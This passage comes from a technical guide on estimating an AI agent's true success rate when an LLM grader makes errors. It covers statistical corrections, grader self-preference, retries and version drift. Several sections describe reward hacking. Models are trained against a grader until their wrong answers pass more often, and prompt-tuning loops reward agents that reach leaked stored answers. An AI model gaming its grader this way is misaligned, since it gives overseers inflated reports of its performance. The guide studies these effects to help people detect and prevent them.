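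For the refund agent, people should agree almost perfectly on whether the payment completed, fairly well on whether the policy allowed it, and less on whether the agent handled the customer well. A team whose agent writes research proposals or strategy papers can't expect a trustworthy success rate from asking a model a general question about quality. The team can use a model for questions with checkable answers, such as whether the sources support the claims, and have several people judge the overall quality.

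High agreement also says nothing about whether the question was the right one, as the satisfaction ratings in *GAUGE* showed.

### When raters disagree or change their criteria

Two people can disagree about a refund run for different reasons, and each reason needs its own remedy. If one of them missed a line in the payment record, rechecking the record settles the disagreement. If the policy doesn't say whether a late delivery extends the refund period, the shop has to decide, add the answer to the criterion and apply it to every run it affects. If both understand the rule and the facts but weigh them differently, a third vote will produce a label but won't make it much more certain.

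Disputed runs are often the hard ones, so leaving them out gives cleaner labels but makes the grader look better than it is on live traffic. The team can instead keep them and report the success rate as a range, counting them first as all failures and then as all successes, because a single figure would depend on who cast the deciding vote. If 10 of the 200 runs in the random sample stayed in dispute, the range would span 5 percentage points.

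People's criteria also change as they rate. Someone might pass the first agent that refunds $42 of a $60 order because the customer seemed content, then fail the fifth agent that does the same after seeing other customers come back for the rest. The two labels follow different rules, so a grader that applies either rule consistently will appear to make mistakes.

A short pilot helps the raters find many of these questions early. They can label 20 or 30 runs that won't count, compare their reasons and write down what they decide, with an example for each borderline case. They should then rate the real sample in random order, because if they rated it by date, a gradual change in their standards would look like a change in the agent. Giving each rater a few of their earlier runs again at the end, without telling them, shows how much their standards have changed.

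If a new kind of case still forces a rule change partway through labelling, the raters have to relabel the earlier runs that the change affects. The grader's prompt needs the same change, and so do the agent's instructions if they conflict with the new rule. The team then has to grade the labelled runs again with the new prompt before calculating agreement, because verdicts from the old prompt don't test the new one.

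## Correcting the success rate for the grader's errors

The refund agent's grader passed 800 of the 1,000 unlabelled runs, a reported success rate of 80%. On 200 random runs that people labelled, it passed 95% of the successes and 45% of the failures. With those two percentages, we can estimate how often the agent really succeeded in the 1,000 unlabelled runs.

### How the errors change the rate

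Let θ be the true success rate, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The runs that pass are either successes that the grader recognised, which make up θ × q1 of all runs, or failures that it missed, which make up (1 − θ) × (1 − q0). The expected reported rate, p, is the sum of the two:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

If the refund agent succeeds 70% of the time, p is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45, or 80%. Other true rates give these results:

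| True success rate | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

The raw figure is too high for an agent that succeeds less than 90% of the time and too low for a better one. A weak agent gives the grader many failures to pass by mistake, while a very good agent gives it almost none, so wrongly rejected successes outweigh the false passes. Lee and colleagues give the general formula for the point at which the two kinds of error cancel:

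crossover = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

The crossover for the refund grader's verdict is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. The stricter rule, which passes a run only if it scores at least 0.9, has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 67%. Its crossover is therefore about 74%, close to the agent's true success rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for θ gives the true rate in terms of the reported one:

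θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the refund agent, it gives (0.80 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. Correcting the stricter rule's 72% with that rule's own error rates also gives 70%.

The correction changes the success rate but not the verdicts on individual runs. About 135 of the 800 runs that the grader passed are probably failures, and the team still doesn't know which ones.

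The 70% is also less certain than it looks, because the team has only estimated the error rates. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of unlabelled runs (1,000), m0 the number of labelled failures (60) and m1 the number of labelled successes (140). Lee and colleagues recommend an interval based on this formula, with small adjustments to the counts that make the interval more reliable for small samples. For the refund agent, the 95% interval runs from 59% to 80%.

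The 200 human labels alone give a more precise estimate. People marked 140 of those runs as successes, which gives 70% with an interval of about 64% to 76%. The corrected estimate, which adds 1,000 graded runs, is only about as precise as one from 75 human labels used directly.

The grader's low specificity is the main cause of the wide margin of error. The specificity was estimated from 60 failed runs, and uncertainty about it accounts for more than half of the formula's numerator. If the grader had rejected 30 of those runs instead of 33, the corrected rate would have been 67%, and if it had rejected 36, the rate would have been 73%. The low specificity also makes the denominator small, which magnifies the numerator. Grading more runs would hardly narrow the margin, which would still be about 9 points either way with an unlimited number of runs.

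Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, and the requirement gets stricter as the true rate moves away from 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena met this requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

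### Youden's J

The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the grader's pass rate on successes minus its pass rate on failures, so the refund grader has a J of 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.50. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that passes successes and failures equally often has a J of 0.

When J is 0.50, a change in the true success rate appears half as large in the reported rate. The correction doubles the reported change to recover its true size, but it also doubles any error in the reported rate. When J is 0.10, the correction multiplies that error by ten.

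*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected rate. The refund grader's interval, about 0.37 to 0.63, is well above zero, but dividing by J could still magnify the result by 1.6 to 2.7 times.

The formula can also produce impossible answers. If the refund grader passed only 40% of a batch, the corrected rate would be −10%, which would mean either that the batch was unusual or that the error rates were wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative rates in an audit of whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

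The correction works much better with a strong grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The grader had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its J was 0.84. To get intervals, the researchers repeatedly redrew the error rates and resampled the 82 papers, keeping each paper's pairs together because they aren't independent. A refund team whose customers each account for several runs could resample by customer instead.

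The correction doesn't help when the grader reports no defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. Because the reported defect rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less for any plausible error rates.

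The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, so the grading model's quality scores had no effect on the result. In a set of 220 conversations, the check failed none, even though the model had noted a suspected bug in 125, so the model's notes were more useful than the result the team was reporting.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because they assumed the specificity and used the share of recurring problem types the grader caught, while the formula needs the share of individual defective conversations it caught. Similarly, the refund team's success rate is measured per run, so its grader's error rates have to be per run too.

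### Starting from the human labels

Rogan-Gladen starts from the grader's figure and uses the labels to repair it. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the version that suits a mediocre grader:

θ = success rate in the human labels + λ × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled runs − grader's pass rate on labelled runs)

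The bracket indicates whether the labelled sample was lucky. If the grader passes a larger share of the unlabelled runs than of the labelled ones, the labelled runs were probably a little worse than average, and the estimate moves up by an amount that depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0 the result is the human rate, and at λ = 1 the full difference between the grader's two pass rates is added, as in the original version of the method. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance, and for a poor grader that λ is close to zero.

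For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best λ has a simple form:

λ = share of all runs that are unlabelled × (success share among passed runs − success share among rejected runs)

In the refund sample, 133 of the 160 runs that the grader passed had succeeded (83%), as had 7 of the 40 it rejected (17.5%). The difference between these rates is 0.66. Of the 1,200 runs, 1,000 are unlabelled, a share of 0.83. λ is the difference multiplied by this share, or about 0.55.

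The grader passed exactly 80% of both the labelled and the unlabelled runs, so the bracketed term is zero and the estimate stays at 70%. Its 95% interval is about 65% to 75%, a margin of 5.4 points compared with 6.4 for the labels alone. In real samples, the two pass rates rarely match exactly. If the grader had passed 84% of the unlabelled runs, PPI++ would have given 72% and Rogan-Gladen 78%. That four-point difference between the samples could easily be chance, but it would have raised the Rogan-Gladen estimate by eight points.

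*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, even the original version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. It also shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no method of this general type is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. In simulations where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

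They then tried both methods on real votes between pairs of chatbots, with about 10% of the votes serving as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is close to no information. The narrower PPI++ intervals don't show that the grader helped, because the 41 to 49 human labels in each test would by themselves give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, by the usual formula. The graders' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, and with graders that weak and so few labels, a team might as well report the labels alone.

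Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for checking this in advance:

effective labels = human labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all runs)]

ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. For the refund grader ρ² is 0.33, so 200 labels do the work of 275. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and using the labels alone if it is below 0.2. The refund grader falls between the two. It saves the team from labelling another 75 runs, which is worth having if the grading is cheap and already done.

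A better grader would help more than a better formula. If code checked the payment record, as suggested earlier, specificity would rise from 55% to 83%. With the same 200 labels and a true rate of 70%, the margins would be:

| Method | Current grader | Grader plus payment checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.5 points | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points | ±4.4 points |

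With the payment checks, PPI++ would make 200 labels worth about 420.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent in a comparison, and the accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Perfect agreement between the grader and the human labels on a small sample also calls for caution, because the correction then treats the grader as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented runs to the labelled set, one false pass and one false rejection, and saying so in the report.

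All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so none of them can correct the raters' own mistakes.

### When conditions change after the labelling

Suppose the team releases a new version of the refund agent and the grader passes 85% of the next 1,000 runs, which nobody has labelled. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.85 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.50, or 80%. PPI++ with the old labels gives only about 73%, because it starts from the old version's 70%.

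If the new version simply succeeds more often, 80% is right and the PPI++ estimate is wrong, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source, which isn't true here. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan-Gladen. They simulated test runs with a true success rate of 50% and labelled runs with true rates from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but the original form of prediction-powered inference and the other corrections they tried did not.

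Their result depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets of runs. They assume this because the grading model and its prompt haven't changed, but acknowledge that the length, style or type of the material could still affect the error rates.

A new version of an agent can easily change those things. Suppose it still succeeds 70% of the time but writes more confident closing messages, so the grader's specificity drops to 45%. The reported rate rises to 83%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates lowers this to 76%, so the team would announce a six-point improvement even though the true success rate hadn't changed.

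The refund team's extra sample, which over-represented runs that led to complaints, shows both sides of the argument. The traffic it came from had a true success rate of 70%, but suppose the team forgot to apply the weights:

| Method | Estimate without weights |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60% |
| PPI++ | 64% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 73% |

Rogan-Gladen is closest because a surplus of failures doesn't bias it. It still misses, because the unweighted specificity of 60% is too high.

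Lee and colleagues' argument is therefore right for changes in how often the agent succeeds, but it doesn't cover changes in how the agent fails. A team usually can't tell the two apart without new labels. Rogan-Gladen is a reasonable stopgap between rounds of labelling, but after a new release the team should label a fresh random sample and go back to PPI++.

### Comparing two agents

Comparisons are more fragile, because the grader may make different errors on each agent's work. Suppose two refund agents both succeed 60% of the time, and the grader runs on the same model as Agent A. It passes 95% of successes for both. But it favours its own model's work, so its specificity is 60% for Agent A and 80% for Agent B:

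| | Agent A (grader's own model) | Agent B (another model) |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Successes passed | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% |
| Failures passed | 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% |
| Reported rate | 73% | 65% |

The grader passes its own model's failures twice as often as the other model's, a ratio close to the 1.8 that Pombal and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on code. This difference is enough to give Agent A an eight-point lead in reported success rate when the two agents' true rates are equal. Agent A's true rate would have to fall to about 45% for the reported rates to match.

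A shared correction makes this worse. If the team measures the error rates only on Agent B and applies them to both agents, Agent B comes out correctly at 60%, but Agent A comes out at 71%. With a shared correction, the corrected difference between the agents is the raw difference divided by J, so a false lead grows by the same factor as a real one. If the team measures the error rates separately on each agent, both come out at 60%.

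Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large then read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the grader's errors and the rest to compare the models. On biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen:

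| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts already ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The grader had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because the correction used Qwen's error rates, it counted nearly all of Gemma's rejected answers as real failures and gave an estimated accuracy of 24% for Gemma, when the true figure was 77%.

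PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but split them between the two models. It was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of the lead was three times the true one, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each model and checking the difference, called ΔJ, before applying the same correction to them all. On biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, too large a gap to safely share a correction. Hiding the final answer made grading unusually hard, so a normal set-up might not produce such extreme figures.

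A small ΔJ doesn't make a shared correction safe, though. On mathematics, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Raw comparisons can also be right by accident. On law questions, Gemma led by 2.5 points under Mistral Large's verdicts, almost exactly the true 2.6, but those verdicts put the models' accuracy at 72% and 70% when it was 33% and 31%.

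The success rate needs correcting even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between agents with no real difference, where a sound statistical test would report a difference 5% of the time. Tests on uncorrected pass-or-fail verdicts reported a difference about 37% of the time in one case, even though the kappa was 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. For ratings on a short numerical scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small difference in how it scores two agents looks significant.

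Correcting for a grader's errors can also make the results less accurate. Lee and colleagues used graders to rank six chatbots and checked how often each grader's ranking exactly matched the one from people's votes. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction raised the match rate from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the rate from 86% to 46%, because estimating error rates from a small labelled sample added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction raised GPT-4.1's match rate from 61% to 75%.

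A team comparing two refund agents should therefore label a random sample from each. Where possible, it should also run both agents on the same requests and calculate the difference request by request, so that unusually hard requests affect both equally.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to redo the correction. Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists, and for the refund agent the main items are:

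- the version of the grading model, its prompt and the rule for a pass
- how the team chose the labelled runs, and whether it had used any of them to adjust the grader
- who labelled the runs, what evidence they saw and how often they agreed
- the sensitivity (133 of 140), the specificity (33 of 60) and J (0.50)
- the method of correction, and whether the labels came from the same version of the agent

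If J is low or its interval comes close to zero, Fiedler's advice is to make a weaker claim, and not to choose the method with the most flattering result. The headline itself can fit in one sentence:

> The grader passed 80% of 1,000 runs. We drew 200 other runs at random from the same traffic and labelled them by hand. Using these 200 runs to correct the grader's pass rate with PPI++, we estimate that the agent succeeds 70% of the time (95% interval: 65% to 75%).

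## What happens when the score becomes a target

The refund team measured its grader on runs where the agent had only one attempt and the verdict didn't affect what the customer received. If the team now has the agent try again after every rejection, customers will receive more of everything the grader passes, including the failures it passes by mistake. The reported success rate can then become less reliable even though the grader hasn't changed.

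The same thing happens when a team sends out the highest-scoring of several drafts, rewrites the agent's prompt until scores go up, or trains a model on outputs that passed. Keeping whatever scores well favours outputs that exploit the grader's weaknesses, even if the agent knows nothing about those weaknesses.

### Retrying until the grader passes

Suppose the refund team allows up to three attempts at each of its harder requests and hands the request to a person if none passes. The rates are those of the complaint-heavy sample before weighting. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures, so it passes 57% + 16% = 73% of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for the share of tasks that end in a correct output:

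true success rate = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the share of attempts that both succeed and pass (0.57), s is the share that pass (0.73), and N is the number of attempts allowed. The first factor is the share of passes that are genuine, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed | Reported success rate | True success rate | Requests ending in a false pass |
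|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 93% | 72% | 20% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% | 21% |
| No limit | 100% | 78% | 22% |

The first row shows 57% instead of 60% because it leaves out successes that the grader rejected. Retrying raises the true success rate, but it raises the reported rate faster, and more customers end up with a false pass. The true rate can't exceed 78% however many retries are allowed, because 22% of passes are false at every attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this ceiling for code that has to pass a set of tests.

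The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true success rate from the reported 98%. With the error rates from single attempts, it gives 0.58 / 0.55, or 105%, because those rates don't apply to outputs the grader has already selected. The team has to label a sample of final outputs instead. It also has to undo each rejected attempt before the next one, so that the agent doesn't pay a customer twice.

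The table assumes that every attempt and every verdict is independent. If the grader repeats its mistakes on the same request, retries can't repair those requests, because the first failed attempt passes and the agent stops. The agent may also fail the same requests every time. With three attempts and the same average rates, the extreme cases are:

| What repeats on the same request | Reported success rate | True success rate |
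|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 77% |
| The grader passes every failure on 40% of requests and none on the rest | 95% | 79% |
| The agent always fails the same 40% of requests | 91% | 60% |
| Both the agent's result and the grader's verdict | 73% | 57% |

The third row is the most misleading. Retries raise the reported rate by 18 points over a single attempt, but they can't solve any request that the agent would otherwise have failed.

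Real systems repeat many of their mistakes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, an older open model, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It solves only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model graders.

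Other automatic checks have the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a math checker's errors on different answers to the same question. Eight answers therefore gave as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

A pass on a later attempt is also less likely to be correct than a pass on an early one, because the requests that need more attempts tend to be hard. On requests that the refund agent solves only 20% of the time, 63% of the same grader's passes would be false. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

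A retry can also make a correct answer wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were correct. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the correct ones. The net gain was only eight answers, even though 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. At those rates of repair and damage, retrying helps only if at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong.

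### Choosing the best-scoring draft

A team can also generate several drafts and send the one with the highest score. This requires a grader that can rank drafts for the same task, and a grader that can separate easy tasks from hard ones may still be unable to do this.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all the answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible gain the grader's choices achieved:

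recovery = (quality of the grader's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

The result was 21%. GPT-5's scores picked out the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs it could have separated. The refund grader would have this problem too, since it gave exactly 0.9 to 290 of its 1,000 runs.

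Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the candidates. Recovery also depended on the grader, ranging across five models from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

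Easy test cases can hide a grader's difficulty in separating answers of similar quality. When Landesberg added an obviously bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the grader was no better at separating the other four answers. A team that uses scores to choose between drafts should therefore test the grader on drafts of similar quality.

More drafts can even make the result worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an invented example with five possible outputs. The grader scores the three common outputs about right but overrates two rare, poor ones, which together make up 4% of what the model produces. The figures below follow from Wahi's probabilities:

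| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The grader's average score is almost exactly right when the agent writes one draft, so an ordinary calibration check would reveal little error. But if the agent writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, poor outputs are no longer rare among the drafts it keeps, which are worse on average than drafts picked at random.

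### Training a model against its grader

Training makes the effect last, because the model itself changes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write four answers to each question in a school mathematics set. The same model then graded the answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Zhou trained the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones, then repeated the cycle once. Zhou also checked the final numbers against the answer key, but did not use the results for grading or training.

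The table gives results on 1,319 test questions. The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the other rows come from one run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader passed | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers passed by Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers passed by Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Wrong answers passed by Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
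| Wrong answers passed by Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong answers passed by all of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The success rate rose by 22 points, but the model learned no mathematics. The training also misled models from other companies that weren't used in it, so switching to another model family afterwards wouldn't have revealed the true accuracy. Training against the three-family panel didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%, and the share passed by a larger model outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

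When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the grader's verdict, the gap between score and accuracy didn't grow, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the grader's verdict, not from the training method.

The gap was this large partly because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by not letting the model reason before answering. Only failures can become false passes, so the gap between the reported and true success rates can't exceed the true failure rate. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The refund agent's gap is now 10 points, and optimising against the grader could raise it to 30 at most. With Gemma as both model and grader, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

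Zhou's remedy makes the grader write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging. On 128 test questions, the grader passed 72% of wrong answers when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. A second grader, which solved the questions without seeing the model's answers, did equally well on the full test set and still accepted 97% of correct answers. Zhou then used that grader for training, and it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

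Having the grader write its own solution first works only if the grader can solve the task. Zhou also had graders choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. With a small model as grader, the gap between the pass rate of the chosen programs and their true success rate was 59 points. The gap grew to 64 points when the model wrote its own solution first. With a larger model, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23. The answers also have to be easy to compare, which is true of numbers but not of research reports.

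The refund team could use the same idea for part of its check. The grader would use the order and the policy to work out what the shop owes before it reads the agent's decision. The team would still need the payment record.

### Tuning prompts in production

Many teams never train a model but do rewrite prompts until the score improves, and some have automated the process. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts and compliance documents. One model proposed changes to a prompt, and the loop kept the changes that raised the score. In four cases the score and the work came apart:

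| What the score showed | What had happened to the work |
|---|---|
| An agent passed all 47 contract cases | It passed 68.1% once it could no longer reach stored answers |
| The score for an agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no more precise at finding defects |
| An agent agreed more often with the labels | It had lost correct tax rules, because some labels were wrong |
| A grader's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | Its prompt was broken, and the software was filling in a default score |

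Only the second case was caused by the grader alone. The other three came from leaked answers, wrong labels and faulty software, but the loop rewarded all four as progress.

Wahi still uses a model to review proposed changes, because no fixed rule can tell whether a new instruction makes sense. But the model only advises, and it can't overrule these checks:

- The agent runs in a closed environment that holds no answers or earlier results.
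- The software rejects a change that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to use tools, or alters the output format.
- The model that proposes changes never sees a held-out set of cases, which the system uses to watch for overfitting.
- A few planted cases have a wrong reference answer that honest work wouldn't produce, so a pass triggers a search for leaks.
- If the pass rate drops after a change, the system restores the previous prompt.

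Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count slightly overstates what the rules achieved, since it includes the broken grading prompt, which a person caught. It also doesn't measure how many bad changes got through.

The evidence that real improvements survived the checks is weak. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

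Rewording the grader's instructions did little to fix it. Over four rounds, Wahi gave a code-quality grader clearer definitions and stricter rules, but its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. This isn't strong evidence, because a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 items, but the change takes almost no effort to test. The refund team's original prompt asked for the score first.

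### When feedback from a grader helps

Agents can still benefit from seeing a grader's feedback. Three attempts raised the refund agent's true success rate on hard requests from 60% to 77%, and Anthropic's builder produced a working program with an evaluator's help. The improvement is larger when the grader has evidence from outside the conversation. If code also checked the payment record, raising specificity to 83%, three attempts would give a reported success rate of 95% and a true rate of 85%.

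Netflix has tested grader feedback on a large scale. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes short explanations of why a subscriber might like a film or series. If a grader rejects an explanation, the model receives the grader's reasons and has up to three more tries. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails. More than 75% eventually passed.

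A pass rate after retries proves little, as the refund example shows, so Netflix also measured what subscribers did. In a five-week experiment with tens of millions of people, those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. The grader had no influence on those figures. However, the comparison group saw no explanations, so the experiment shows that the whole system was useful but not how much the grader added.

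Feedback also can't replace a capable model. Three of the four writing models that Netflix tried made most of their gains within three or four retries, but fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations had passed after 12.

For the refund agent, it is reasonable to limit retries to two or three, base the verdict partly on the payment record, and have people label a random sample of final outputs. The agent and the people tuning its prompt should never see those labels. Wahi recommends a final test set that nobody has used for any decision, including when to stop tuning.

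### Keeping the figure reliable

A grader's error rates can change even when nobody optimises against it, so the refund team needs a routine:

1. Fix the version of the grading model and the wording of its prompt.
2. Store a set of runs with human labels, and regrade it after any change to either.
3. Label a small random sample of new runs every month.
4. Compare the verdicts with what happened later, such as reopened tickets.

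A newer grading model isn't always stricter, or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and the ranking changed. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written reasons still differed between proposals.

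Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of the grader with about 200 grading calls on stored items. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the scores barely separate good items from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use the new version. If the order of the items has changed by more than the grader's normal variation, the team should keep the old version or rescore everything. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the team can recalibrate.

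However, a small stored set can understate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of the 48 stored proposals but 33% of a larger pool. Disagreement may have been lower on the stored set because half of its proposals were clearly good or clearly flawed. The refund team's stored set should therefore include borderline runs.

The stored set and the monthly sample detect different problems. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that stored runs and their labels never change, so a shift in their scores has to come from the grader. But the stored set can't show whether the grader grades new kinds of request accurately. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree less with people because the cases have changed, and only new labels reveal the drop in agreement.

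Netflix has people rate about 300 explanations a week, with at least three raters for each. It raises an alert if the grader's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. There were no alerts during the five weeks. The test is lenient because disagreement among the raters widens the permitted range. Reading the samples also revealed explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing, which no agreement figure would have shown.

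The refund team could label far fewer runs. Fifty runs a month would include about 15 failures, and if the grader rejected eight of them, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 30% to 75%. The team could therefore detect only a large change in specificity from one month's labels. After four months it would have about 60 failures, as many as in its original sample, if neither the agent nor the grader had changed.

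Later outcomes take less effort to collect but miss most false passes. In the traffic behind the complaint-heavy sample, customers complained after about 5% of the runs the grader passed and 31% of those it rejected, so the verdicts do carry information. But complaints followed only 28 of the estimated 136 false passes. Like the waiting period in Zendesk's billing rule, they miss customers who haven't noticed a problem. A low complaint rate therefore doesn't confirm the success rate, but a rising rate among passed runs is a warning.

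Some results should make the team stop using the grader's figure and report the human labels alone:

- The grader passes failures almost as often as successes.
- After an update, most scores on the stored set are identical.
- A run passes a planted case that has a wrong reference answer.
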